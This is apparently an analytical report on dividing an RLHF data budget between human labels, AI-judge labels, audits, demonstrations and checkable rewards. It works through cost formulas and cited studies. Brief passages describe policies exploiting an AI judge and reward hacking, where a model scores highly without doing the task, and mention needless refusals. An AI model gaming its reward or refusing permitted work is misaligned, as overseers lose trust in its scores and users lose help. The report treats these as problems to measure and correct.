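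Much of the gold labels' value came from the annotators' tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points under the full protocol with outside tools. In a similar test, filtering by AI judges alone gained 0.1 points. An unaided crowdworker may therefore be only slightly better than an AI judge for this purpose, and a lab that pays for human labels should give its annotators good tools.

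This evidence supports guided mixing but doesn't refute the fixed-budget result. Liu and colleagues never compared their pipeline with human or AI data of equal cost, and they used much stronger AI judges than Banerjee and colleagues did. The difference in method is still a plausible reason for the different results. In a simple pool, a gold label is only one of tens of thousands of labels, but guided mixing can use it as an example in the prompts for many AI judgments, to reveal a weak spot in the reward model and to help filter millions of other pairs.

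The paper also offers an example budget of $50,000, but the planned purchases exceed it. The 50,000 gold labels at 50 cents each and 500,000 silver labels at 5 cents each use all the money, leaving none for the several million automatically filtered pairs at a cent each. Buying only 300,000 silver labels would leave $10,000 for a million filtered pairs.

### Sending the hard cases to people

A laboratory can also let an AI judge label everything and ask people only about the pairs it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find those pairs with a reward model:

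1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. For each pair, the method subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one. A large positive margin means the label fits the general pattern in the data. A negative margin means it conflicts with that pattern.
3. The method reverses the labels with the most negative margins automatically and sends the next group to people.
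4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with comfortable margins. The doubtful AI labels stay out, and the process repeats.

The team ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. People supplied labels for 6% of the dialogue data and 7% of the summarization data. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose to 89.6% for dialogue and 88.0% for summarization, from 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o alone. The next table gives the results of DPO training on each set of labels, as win rates against the starting model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

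| Labels | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues changed many of the human labels before testing their method. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed every label it disagreed with (25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summarization labels), and treated the result as the truth. They did this because both datasets contain many annotator errors, and DPO did work better on the altered labels. But the method was then recovering labels that a reward model could already predict, and its simulated annotators never made a mistake. Real annotators are likely to make most of their mistakes on the hard pairs that the method sends them, so 6% is probably too optimistic.

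It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing hard pairs. In a smaller test on dialogue, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. When people still labeled the hard pairs, but their labels were not repeated and doubtful AI labels were not removed, accuracy reached only 75.8%. This fits the explanation that pooling fails because a few correct labels have little effect among many wrong ones. The random human labels in the table had no repetition or cleaning either. A fair test of routing would treat them the same way, and they might do nearly as well, since random selection has often matched active selection elsewhere.

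Several related methods reduce the need for human labels without routing pairs to people:

- *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains a small language model on a human-labelled subset and has it label the remaining pairs. Pairs on which the small model is more confident count for more in training.
- *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) spreads a small set of labels to other pairs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation, training on the probe's labels with IPO beat training on 50,000 original labels, about 100 times as many as the probe had used. With DPO, the original labels won.
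- *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain cases from a reward model to a stronger AI judge. A laboratory could put this step before the human one, so that people see only the cases that the stronger judge also finds difficult.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of dividing a fixed budget between paying people for correct answers and paying them to compare AI-generated ones. Their method learns the split, and they prove that with enough data its estimates are as precise as possible. The method estimates statistical quantities and doesn't train a policy, so a laboratory can't take its best split directly from this result.

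### Which judgments to hand over

AI judges do best on questions with a correct answer. Liu and colleagues combined all their AI judges into one and compared it with their best reward model, which had learned from human-guided data. The combined judge scored higher on two benchmarks of correctness (89.6% versus 87.2%, and 87.8% versus 83.4%), but the reward model scored higher on a benchmark of people's preferences (79.8% versus 75.7%). They also report that AI models checked mathematics and code more efficiently and reliably than their annotators did.

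Qualities that can be defined by written rules are also good candidates for AI feedback, as *Constitutional AI* showed with harmlessness. An AI judge can apply a page of guidelines to every pair, then apply a revised version the next day. Overtraining is still a danger, and it made some of Anthropic's models too harsh or led them to answer most of the provocative prompts with "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Anthropic reduced the problem by rewording the principles and training on the judge's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels. Human labels are most useful for qualities that are hard to write down, such as tone, humor and the right amount of detail.

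The hypothetical laboratory could have an AI judge label 200,000 pairs of current responses for about $2,000 and send the most doubtful 6% to people. Three human votes on each of those 12,000 pairs, at $1.30 a vote, would cost $46,800. Even with twice as many pairs, the total would be well under half of the $260,000 budget.

Routing by margins can, however, miss consistent errors by the AI judge. If the judge nearly always prefers the more confident answer, the reward model learns to reward confidence and gives the judge's wrong labels large positive margins. Those pairs then look like the easiest in the dataset, so they aren't sent to people for labeling. Xu and colleagues check for this by showing people a sample of high-margin pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or under 200 of the invented laboratory's pairs. That is enough to catch a judge that gets the task wrong, but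 it could easily miss a bias that affects one pair in fifty. The laboratory should therefore also have people judge a larger random sample of the pairs that look easy.

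## How many human labels are needed to check an AI judge

A laboratory that trains on AI labels, or uses them to compare models, needs to know how those labels differ from people's choices. Measuring agreement on a small sample isn't enough. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that ran statistical tests directly on AI judges' scores. On rating scales, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement between judge and people was around 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so a small bias looks like a real difference.

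### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines many AI labels with a few human ones to estimate an average. Suppose the invented laboratory wants to know how often people would prefer its new policy's responses to the old policy's. It could take these steps:

1. The AI judge compares the two policies' responses to 10,000 prompts and prefers the new policy on 60% of them.
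2. The laboratory picks 1,000 of these pairs at random, and people judge them too.
3. On those 1,000 pairs, the judge prefers the new policy 61% of the time and people prefer it 54% of the time. The judge therefore overrates the new policy by 7 points.
4. The laboratory subtracts 7 points from 60% and estimates that people prefer the new policy 53% of the time.

This estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, as long as people label a random sample of the pairs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for samples of any size. If people label only the pairs that are easiest to read, the 7-point correction may be wrong for the rest.

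If the judge's choices are only weakly related to people's, this estimate can be noisier than one from the human labels alone. The usual remedy is to give the AI labels less weight:

estimate = human average + b × (judge's average on all pairs − judge's average on the audited pairs)

The best b is the covariance of the human and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels. With b = 1, the example again gives 54 + 60 − 61 = 53%, and with b = 0.7 it gives 53.3%. At the best b, the variance of the estimate is

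σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + σ²ρ²/N

Here N is the number of pairs the AI judges, n is the number that people also judge, σ² is the variance of the human labels, and ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels on the same pair. The first term comes from the part of people's choices that the judge can't predict, so only more human labels reduce it. The second comes from the part the judge can predict, so cheap AI labels are enough to reduce it.

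### The cheapest share of human labels

Let f = n/N be the share of AI-labelled pairs that people also judge. Doubling both n and N doubles the cost and halves the variance, so cost multiplied by variance depends only on f:

σ² × [(1 − ρ²)c_human + ρ²c_AI + ρ²c_human × f + (1 − ρ²)c_AI / f]

The third term grows with f and the fourth shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the cheapest share:

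n/N = √((1 − ρ²)c_AI / (ρ²c_human))

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent rule from the judge's average squared error. The table shows the rule's results when a human label costs 130 times as much as an AI label, the ratio Banerjee and colleagues estimated for helpfulness.

| Correlation ρ | Pairs that people also judge | Share of money spent on people | Saving against human labels alone | Saving if AI labels were free |
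|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 4 | 97% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 7 | 95% | 17% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 11 | 92% | 40% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 24 | 85% | 73% | 81% |

With ρ = 0.7, the laboratory can match the precision of 1,000 human labels by buying 554 human labels and about 6,200 AI labels. At $1.30 per human label and one cent per AI label, that costs $782 instead of $1,300.

Most of the money still goes to human labelers, so a cheaper judge would help little. A more accurate judge helps more, but its higher price can cancel the gain. For example, a judge that costs ten cents a label needs a correlation of 0.84 to match a one-cent judge with a correlation of 0.7.

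The laboratory doesn't know ρ in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating it from human labels on the first 200 items. A rough estimate is enough, because if the true value is 0.7 and the laboratory plans for 0.6 or 0.8, its bill rises by less than 1%.

In a test on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, Angelopoulos and colleagues reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual budget. Both raters were AI models. The expensive one was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which voted ten times on each pair, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's choices. A judge is unlikely to predict people's choices that well, so the saving with human labels would probably be smaller.

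### Disagreement among people limits the saving

If people and the judge both choose each option half the time, the correlation is twice their agreement rate minus one, so a correlation of 0.7 requires 85% agreement. The judge that Lee and colleagues used for summaries agreed with people 78% of the time, which implies a correlation of 0.56 and a saving of 23%. The AI judges in Liu and colleagues' study matched verified labels on only 63% of subjective pairs, which implies a saving of about 2%.

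Disagreement between annotators limits how much a better judge can raise these figures, because no judge can predict one annotator's mistakes or unusual tastes. If two people agree at a rate A, ρ² can't exceed 2A − 1, the same quantity that measured the information in a noisy label. At the 63% agreement in Bai and colleagues' data, the limit is 0.26, so even a perfect judge whose labels were free would save only 26% of the human labels. At 80% agreement, it could save 60%.

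*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for ranking models. The laboratory has to keep collecting human labels because people's choices are noisy. It would not need them if the judge reproduced every human choice.

As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, where each human label counts for about 1.5, and too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. He also sets a minimum of 15 human labels. By the first rule, even a perfect judge wouldn't be worth using on data as noisy as Bai and colleagues'. That rule may be too strict, since such a judge would still cut the cost by 18% at one cent a label. But this saves only about $230 on a $1,300 audit, which may not justify the effort of setting up the judge.

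### When the judge is no better than the model

AI judges are least useful for testing the newest models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Adding more AI labels doesn't change this limit.

The theorem applies to right-or-wrong scores, randomly sampled items and corrections that are right on average. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

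To see why the limit exists, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and a judge grades the answers with 90% accuracy. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model. At best, it flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so half of its flags are false alarms. Then ρ² is 0.44, so the AI labels save at most 44% of the human labels. At worst, the judge approves every answer. It still agrees with the true scores 90% of the time, but its labels don't help identify the wrong answers.

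The saving is even smaller if the laboratory uses an older model's answers as the answer key and the new model is right whenever the older one is. On yes-or-no questions, both models then give the same answer whenever the new one is wrong, so the key marks every wrong answer as correct. It marks answers as wrong only where the new model has improved on the older one. Dorner and colleagues show that in this case the AI labels save at most 11% of the human labels. Without a correction, the key would also rank better models below worse ones.

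Dorner and colleagues measured the largest possible savings in human labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. Savings stayed below half except when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and they were often much smaller on MMLU. In earlier studies the paper reviews, AI labels rarely increased the effective number of human labels by more than 50%, which would let you buy a third fewer.

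An AI judge can save more human labels when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum saving rises from half of the human labels to three quarters.

The theorem often doesn't apply when a lab compares two similar policies, because the model's score is then its win rate, which is often lower than the judge's rate of agreement with people. For example, if the new policy wins 53% of the time and the judge agrees with people 78% of the time, the theorem sets no limit, although disagreement among people still does.

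### Choosing which pairs to audit

The cheapest share above assumes that every pair is equally likely to go to a person. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it is better to make each pair's chance of going to a person proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that pair, up to a maximum of 1. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, a pair where it gives one response a 60% chance of winning should go to a person about 2.2 times as often as a pair where it gives 95%. The laboratory then weights each human label by one over the pair's chance of being sent to a person, which keeps the estimate right on average.

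This method must give every pair some chance of a human audit, including pairs the judge labels with high confidence, unlike a method that sends only doubtful pairs to people.

In practice, choosing pairs this way adds little unless difficulty varies a lot and the laboratory can predict it. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, it clearly beat a fixed audit rate on a set containing only the easiest and hardest Chatbot Arena pairs, but not on the full set. It also helped little on a question-answering dataset with real human labels.

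Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, used a simulation to compare ways of choosing which items to audit with human labels. Their method learns from earlier audits which items have the least predictable human labels, and it needed about 10% fewer labels than random auditing. Auditing items on which the AI judges were uncertain did no better than random auditing, and auditing items on which they disagreed with each other did markedly worse. The judges can disagree about an item whose human label is predictable, and auditing that item adds little information.

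A laboratory may also need to divide its human labels among several tasks. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, 2026) presents a method that assigns more labels to important tasks where the AI's errors are hard to predict, and identifies those tasks as labels arrive. It needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an equal split in one case and up to 4.5% fewer in another.

### Deciding when to stop

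A laboratory might want to check the results after every batch of labels and stop as soon as they are precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow this, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. The method of Gao, Hu and colleagues produces intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the laboratory can stop at any time.

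The method works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if it were true. The method rejects the value once the gambler has $20. If the value is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20.

The researchers used this method to estimate how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people's choices on Chatbot Arena, with help from three cheaper AI judges. The estimate was about 62%. They needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

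Being able to stop at any time requires more human labels, however. With a sample size fixed in advance, an ordinary interval of the same width would need only about 360 human labels and no AI judge. A laboratory that can commit to a sample size should therefore do so, and keep these methods for continuous monitoring. Gao, Hu and colleagues also assume that the mix of items stays the same and that human labels contain no errors.

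### Combining judges and types of human label

Li (2026) found in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that keeping only the most accurate of several judges can be a mistake when a laboratory has human-checked labels to calibrate against. Calibration here means learning how much weight to give each judge's vote and adjusting the combined probability to match how often it proves right. A judge that is right 30% of the time is then as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the laboratory can reverse the first judge's votes.

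Li used half of the pairs in RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 difficult comparisons, for calibration. The prediction loss was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with only the best five. Without calibration, dropping weak judges sometimes helped.

Better probabilities could raise ρ and reduce the number of human labels needed. But the benchmark has settled answers, and Li did not count the cost of running the judges. At one cent each, 174 judgments cost $1.74, more than a human label. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) address this cost by choosing a suitably priced subset of judges for each item. They then collect human labels for the items where that subset is most uncertain, and pay for both judges and labels from a single budget.

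The laboratory may also be able to buy a cheaper kind of human label. Dong and colleagues study a setting where two AI models each score an item, and a person can either provide the true score or just say which AI score is closer to it. The paper calls the second answer a preference, though it compares two scores rather than two responses.

Preferences are worth buying when the ratio of a true score's price to a preference's price is higher than the ratio of the information they add to the AI scores. For example, if a true score adds ten units of information and a preference adds two, the laboratory should buy some preferences whenever a true score costs more than five times as much as a preference. Unless preferences already give all the information in the true scores, the laboratory can't buy only preferences, because the error grows without limit as the share of true scores approaches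 zero.

Dong and colleagues tested their method, PCAL, on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. They estimated how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think". PCAL's confidence intervals were narrower than those from spending the whole budget on true scores, and they still contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended.

However, the researchers derived the preferences from the existing human ratings, so the preferences contained no errors beyond those in the ratings. They also assumed that a true score cost 20 to 200 times as much as a preference, but someone who has read a request closely enough to say which of two scores is closer to the true one could probably rate it in a few more seconds. The method seems better suited to cases where finding the true answer takes a long investigation but a quick check is often right.

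### Why a corrected average does not correct training

All of these methods estimate a quantity, such as a win rate, for a fixed population of items, but a policy learns from how the scores of different responses compare. Subtracting 7 points from every score the judge gives would correct its average but leave those comparisons unchanged, so the policy would learn the same thing. To improve training, the laboratory needs to know which responses the judge overrates.

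The same idea can correct a training loss instead of an average. The laboratory would compute the loss on all the AI labels, then add the difference between the human-label and AI-label losses on the audited pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their theory to convex problems, which include ordinary regression. Training a neural reward model is not a convex problem, and a large model might memorize a few hundred audited labels.

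An accurate correction can become outdated because training changes the policy's responses. Suppose a judge overrates confident answers by 20 points and 10% of the policy's answers are confident. An audit would find an average bias of 2 points. If training against this judge makes 90% of the answers confident, the average bias grows to 18 points, and the old correction removes only 2 of them. The formulas above don't predict how far this overoptimization will go.

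The laboratory therefore has to repeat the audit on the current policy's responses after each round of training. Ten audits at $782 each would cost about 3% of the invented laboratory's budget. If the judge's rating of the policy rises between rounds but people's rating doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the judge. With 554 audited pairs and 85% agreement, the margin of error on the gap between the two ratings is about 3 points, so the audit would reveal an 18-point bias but could easily miss a 2-point one.

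## Setting the budget

A laboratory can use repeated audits to measure whether people prefer its newest policy, and by how much. It can use the same measurements to compare how much each kind of spending improves the model, and divide its budget accordingly.

### Equal gains from the last dollar

A lab should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on each option brings the same gain. Suppose the last $1,000 of fresh human labels raised the win rate by half a point and the last $1,000 of AI labels by a tenth of a point. Moving $1,000 from AI labels to human ones would improve the model at no extra cost. If the first dollar spent on an option would bring less gain than the last dollar spent on the others, that option should get no money.

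Changing the penalty costs little, but it affects what every purchase is worth. Let g(x, β) be the model's quality after the laboratory spends x on labels and trains with penalty weight β. The labels' worth depends on

G(x) = the highest value of g(x, β) over all β

so the laboratory has to find the best penalty again after each purchase, before it measures the gain. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, labels that halve the coefficient b seem to bring only half their true gain if the policy stays at its old distance.

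The best split of a budget between fresh labels and AI labels can depend little on the price of each label. Suppose each doubling of spending on fresh labels adds 3 points of quality, and each doubling of spending on AI labels adds 1 point. The gain from one more dollar is then proportional to 3/x for fresh labels and 1/y for AI labels, where x and y are the amounts already spent. These gains are equal when spending on fresh labels is three times spending on AI labels, even if an AI label costs a hundredth as much. Under this logarithmic rule, a lower price raises the quality that a given sum buys, but not the gain from doubling that sum.

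Real curves depart from this rule. The AI data that Banerjee and colleagues tested stopped helping after a few hundred dollars, so further money was better spent elsewhere. With human data, Qwen needed about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, just to recover from its early losses on summarization. A laboratory that judged human labels by the first $1,000 would have dropped them too early. When the first dollars bring no improvement, a laboratory has to compare whole purchases and run trials large enough to reach the point where the data starts to help.

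Spending on one input can also raise the value of another. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues this for training tasks and computing. If a model attempts each task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, the computing for one task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Paying $2,000 for a task instead of $200 then raises the combined cost by 69%, so the expensive task is the better purchase if it teaches the model at least 1.7 times as much. Mechanize is a vendor with an interest in high task prices, and a laboratory that runs its own model may pay far less than $15 per million tokens. The reasoning still applies to labels, because a cheap label that teaches the model nothing wastes the computing spent on it.

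### The procedure and what it costs

Cheap tests should come first because each one can make a later purchase unnecessary. The costs below are for the invented laboratory, which pays $1.30 a comparison, and exclude computing and staff time.

| Step | What the laboratory does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit current outputs | Has people compare 1,000 current responses with the reference policy's, and reads a sample | $1,300 |
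| 2. Sweep the penalty | Trains at five penalties and has people compare neighboring policies | $5,200 |
| 3. Test the old labels | Has people judge old and current pairs, and checks the old reward model against them | $4,680 |
| 4. Try AI labels | Has an AI judge label 200,000 current pairs, and people compare the new policy with the old one | $3,300 |
| 5. Buy a small fresh batch | Buys 5,000 labels on random pairs and 5,000 on high-variance pairs | $13,000 |
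| 6. Measure the gain | Has people compare three continued runs with the starting policy | $3,900 |

These steps cost $31,380, or 12% of the budget. The order of the fourth and fifth steps matters most. If AI labels improve the policy, the fresh batch should start from the improved version. Otherwise the laboratory pays people to teach the model what an AI judge could have taught it for one cent per label.

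The laboratory then decides whether to continue. It has $228,620 left. Each new round should be as large as all the fresh labels bought so far, which means rounds of 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. If the rounds stayed the same size, each would soon improve quality by less than people can detect. When annotators agree 63% of the time, a test with 1,000 comparisons misses a true win rate of 56% about half the time. If quality rises with the logarithm of the number of labels, doubling the total each round keeps the gain per round steady, so it remains measurable.

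Each round also needs a new penalty sweep and a direct comparison with the previous policy, which together cost $6,500. The round of 10,000 labels costs $19,500 in all. The round of 80,000 costs $110,500, as much as the three before it combined, and under the logarithmic rule it gains no more than the round of 10,000 did. The laboratory should buy it only if it has no better use for $110,500. (These rounds determine when the laboratory stops to measure. Within a round, it should keep sending annotators the latest policy's responses.)

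Banerjee and colleagues suggest measuring the share of responses that stop mid-sentence as a nearly free check between evaluations. Among their models trained on AI data, this share moved in the opposite direction to the win rate whenever the win rate changed by more than a point. A sharp rise in the share is a reason to run a full evaluation early, but a steady share does not mean that further training is safe.

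### When online collection pays for itself

Continuous online collection, with model updates after every small batch, needs software and staff that a one-time order does not. Let F be that extra fixed cost, p the price of a label, N the number of offline labels the laboratory would otherwise buy, and g the gain in data efficiency. Online collection pays when

F < N × (1 − 1/g) × p

In the simulation by Asghari and colleagues, fewer than 20,000 online labels were as effective as 200,000 offline ones, which saves about 180,000 labels. If F is an invented $500,000, the break-even price is $500,000 / 180,000, or about $2.78 a label. With the more cautious threefold gain, the laboratory saves about 133,000 labels and breaks even at $3.75 a label.

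| Price per label | Net saving, tenfold gain | Net saving, threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 (short chats) | −$266,000 | −$327,000 |
| $4.07 (long answers) | $233,000 | $43,000 |
| $100 (expert items) | $17.5 million | $12.8 million |

Cutting the gain from tenfold to threefold raises the break-even price by only about a third, because a threefold gain still saves two thirds of the labels. The size of the gain matters more if online labels cost extra, as they may when annotators have to be on call. If online labels cost twice as much, the break-even price is $3.13 with a tenfold gain and $7.50 with a threefold one.

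The break-even price also depends on how many labels a laboratory needs. If it needs only 20,000 offline labels, it saves at most 18,000 of them, and the break-even price rises to nearly $28. Reusing the system lowers the price. If four models share the $500,000, and each would otherwise need 200,000 labels, the break-even price is $0.69 with a tenfold gain and $0.94 with a threefold gain.

The hypothetical laboratory can't afford a $500,000 system, but it doesn't need to update its model after every 64 labels. It can send annotators a new batch every week or two, which makes the labels somewhat less fresh but takes much less engineering. If labels cost $1.30 each and batch collection needs only a third as many, it is cheaper than buying 200,000 more labels of the old kind as long as setup costs less than about $173,000.

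### Chat quality, expert work and rare failures

For ordinary chat quality, human labels are fairly cheap and AI judges are useful, so AI labels can supply most of the volume. The money for human labels should go first to audits and doubtful pairs, then to fresh batches as long as they produce a measurable gain.

Writing quality may need more human input. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that off-the-shelf AI judges systematically undervalue expert human writing compared with fluent model prose, so training against such a judge would teach the policy to write worse. The paper's remedy is to train a reward model to score published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles above the output of current models. This requires no new annotation, but it works only where plenty of excellent examples already exist.

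Expert labels are expensive, but laboratories buy relatively few of them. At $100 an item, the $500,000 online system pays for itself only if the laboratory would otherwise buy at least 5,600 items, assuming the system cuts the number needed tenfold, or 7,500 if it cuts the number threefold. A smaller buyer gets more from expert work that it can reuse. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes how Snorkel AI, a data company, worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to find patients with HER2-positive disease. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The final model classified HER2 status with 93% accuracy. That figure may overstate its performance if it was measured on the same 3,200 records, but the method let a few thousand expert labels guide a much larger automatic effort.

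Rare safety failures need a separate budget because fixing them barely changes the average win rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 gets a dangerous answer from both the old policy and a new one, and labels then fix all of the new policy's failures. Its win rate against the old one rises from 50% to 100% on those prompts, but by only 0.05 percentage points overall. Detecting that change with randomly chosen prompts would take nearly 4 million comparisons, so applying the equal-gain rule to win rates would leave no budget for safety labels.

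The laboratory should instead write prompts that are likely to cause the failure and measure the failure rate on those. If one response in five fails, a sample of 500 measures the rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. The laboratory also needs a target for ordinary use, such as fewer than one dangerous response in 10,000. To be 95% confident that it has met that target, it has to check about 30,000 random responses and find no failures. An AI filter can do most of the checking, but people still need to check a random sample of the responses it passes, because it may not recognize the failure. The laboratory should spend on safety until it meets the target, then divide the rest of the budget by the equal-gain rule.

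Conservative training can't replace these labels, because a policy that stays close to a flawed reference policy keeps its flaws. Suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 2 points below the alternatives. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the optimal policy gives the dangerous answer about 0.14% of the time at β = 1 and 0.02% at β = 0.5. But if the reward model fails to detect the danger and scores the answer like any other, the rate stays at 1% for any β.

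AI judges can apply safety rules at scale once people have written them. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey such work, including a method that breaks safe behavior into small statements a judge can check. The method greatly reduced needless refusals while the model stayed helpful. But they report that criteria written by language models tend to neglect safety limits, and that small changes in wording can alter a safety judge's verdicts. People should therefore write the rules and test several wordings of each before training on them.

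### Demonstrations and comparisons

If the model never gives a safe and useful answer to some kind of prompt, comparing its own responses can't provide one, so a person can write the answer instead. Training the model to imitate such demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning) also produces a better reference policy.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They did more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, covering summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Each model started without task-specific training and learned first from demonstrations, then from comparisons, mostly through DPO. The runs used 100 to 20,000 examples in total across the two stages.

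Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, the best share of comparisons grew, often to about 75%. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

Using no demonstrations hurt performance, especially in mathematics. The untuned model often answered in a word or two, and DPO on 10,000 examples did not teach it to set out its steps in the required format. Using a tenth of the examples as demonstrations fixed this, and similarly small shares improved results on mathematics tests by 15% to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues found that loosening the penalty instead helped a little. Both results fit the view that a poor reference policy limits training.

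Those results are based on equal prices for demonstrations and comparisons. The paper cites human labor prices of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. The researchers also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, and it was still better to spend most of a large budget on comparisons unless demonstrations were much cheaper. Expert answers take a long time to write, so realistic prices probably favor comparisons even more. However, GPT-4o graded two of the four tasks, and no experiment collected new labels during training.

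The invented laboratory is well past the stage where demonstrations dominate, since its model follows instructions and it owns 200,000 comparisons. It should buy demonstrations only for behavior its model lacks. To test for this, it can sample 100 responses to the relevant prompts. If none is good enough to reward, the laboratory needs demonstrations. If a few are, comparisons can make such responses more common.

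### What checkable rewards and rubrics have changed

Some tasks need neither kind of example for each answer. A verifiable reward is a score from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. As *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, this works only where a checkable right answer exists. For other tasks, an expert can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "states the filing deadline", and an AI judge checks each one.

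People still have to build the tasks and write the criteria. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at startups that sell training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt tasks. Most quoted prices were between $200 and $2,000 a task, and contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. At those prices, the invented laboratory's whole budget would buy 130 to 1,300 tasks. Some of them would teach the model nothing because it would always fail or always succeed.

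The checks can also be wrong. Interviewees' top concerns included reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and that 59.4% of 138 problems in a spot check had substantial faults.

Spending on environments is hard to estimate. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put the company's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would reach only $250 million, but the two accounts could both be right, since a company can discuss a larger budget than it commits to in signed contracts.

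Total spending on human work has grown alongside these methods. Sacra puts Mercor's annualized gross revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025, about a quarter of its October 2026 level. According to 硅星人, Handshake, another vendor, estimates that several leading AI companies' annual spending on human data, including RLHF data, is close to $1 billion. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, according to a Forbes figure cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

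These figures show that checkable rewards have not replaced paid human work. None of them separates simple comparisons from expert tasks and rubrics, so spending on simple comparisons may have risen or fallen. The descriptions of what laboratories buy suggest a shift toward experts who define tasks and standards.

### Whether comparisons still matter

Comparisons still seem to be needed, even when programs check what is checkable and rubrics cover the rest. The best evidence comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, using different prompts. Practicing lawyers then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

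The researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order of quality, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and took less than half as long as rubric scoring, which averaged 0.150. AI graders showed the same pattern.

Those correlations combine about 50 judgments per task, so they exaggerate how reliable a single judgment is. One comparison matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. A comparison still carried about 16 times as much information as a rubric score, by the earlier formula for noisy labels. That ratio is very uncertain and would be under 3 at the low end of the paper's confidence interval for the gap. Even at that low end, comparisons would give more than five times as much information per hour of a lawyer's time.

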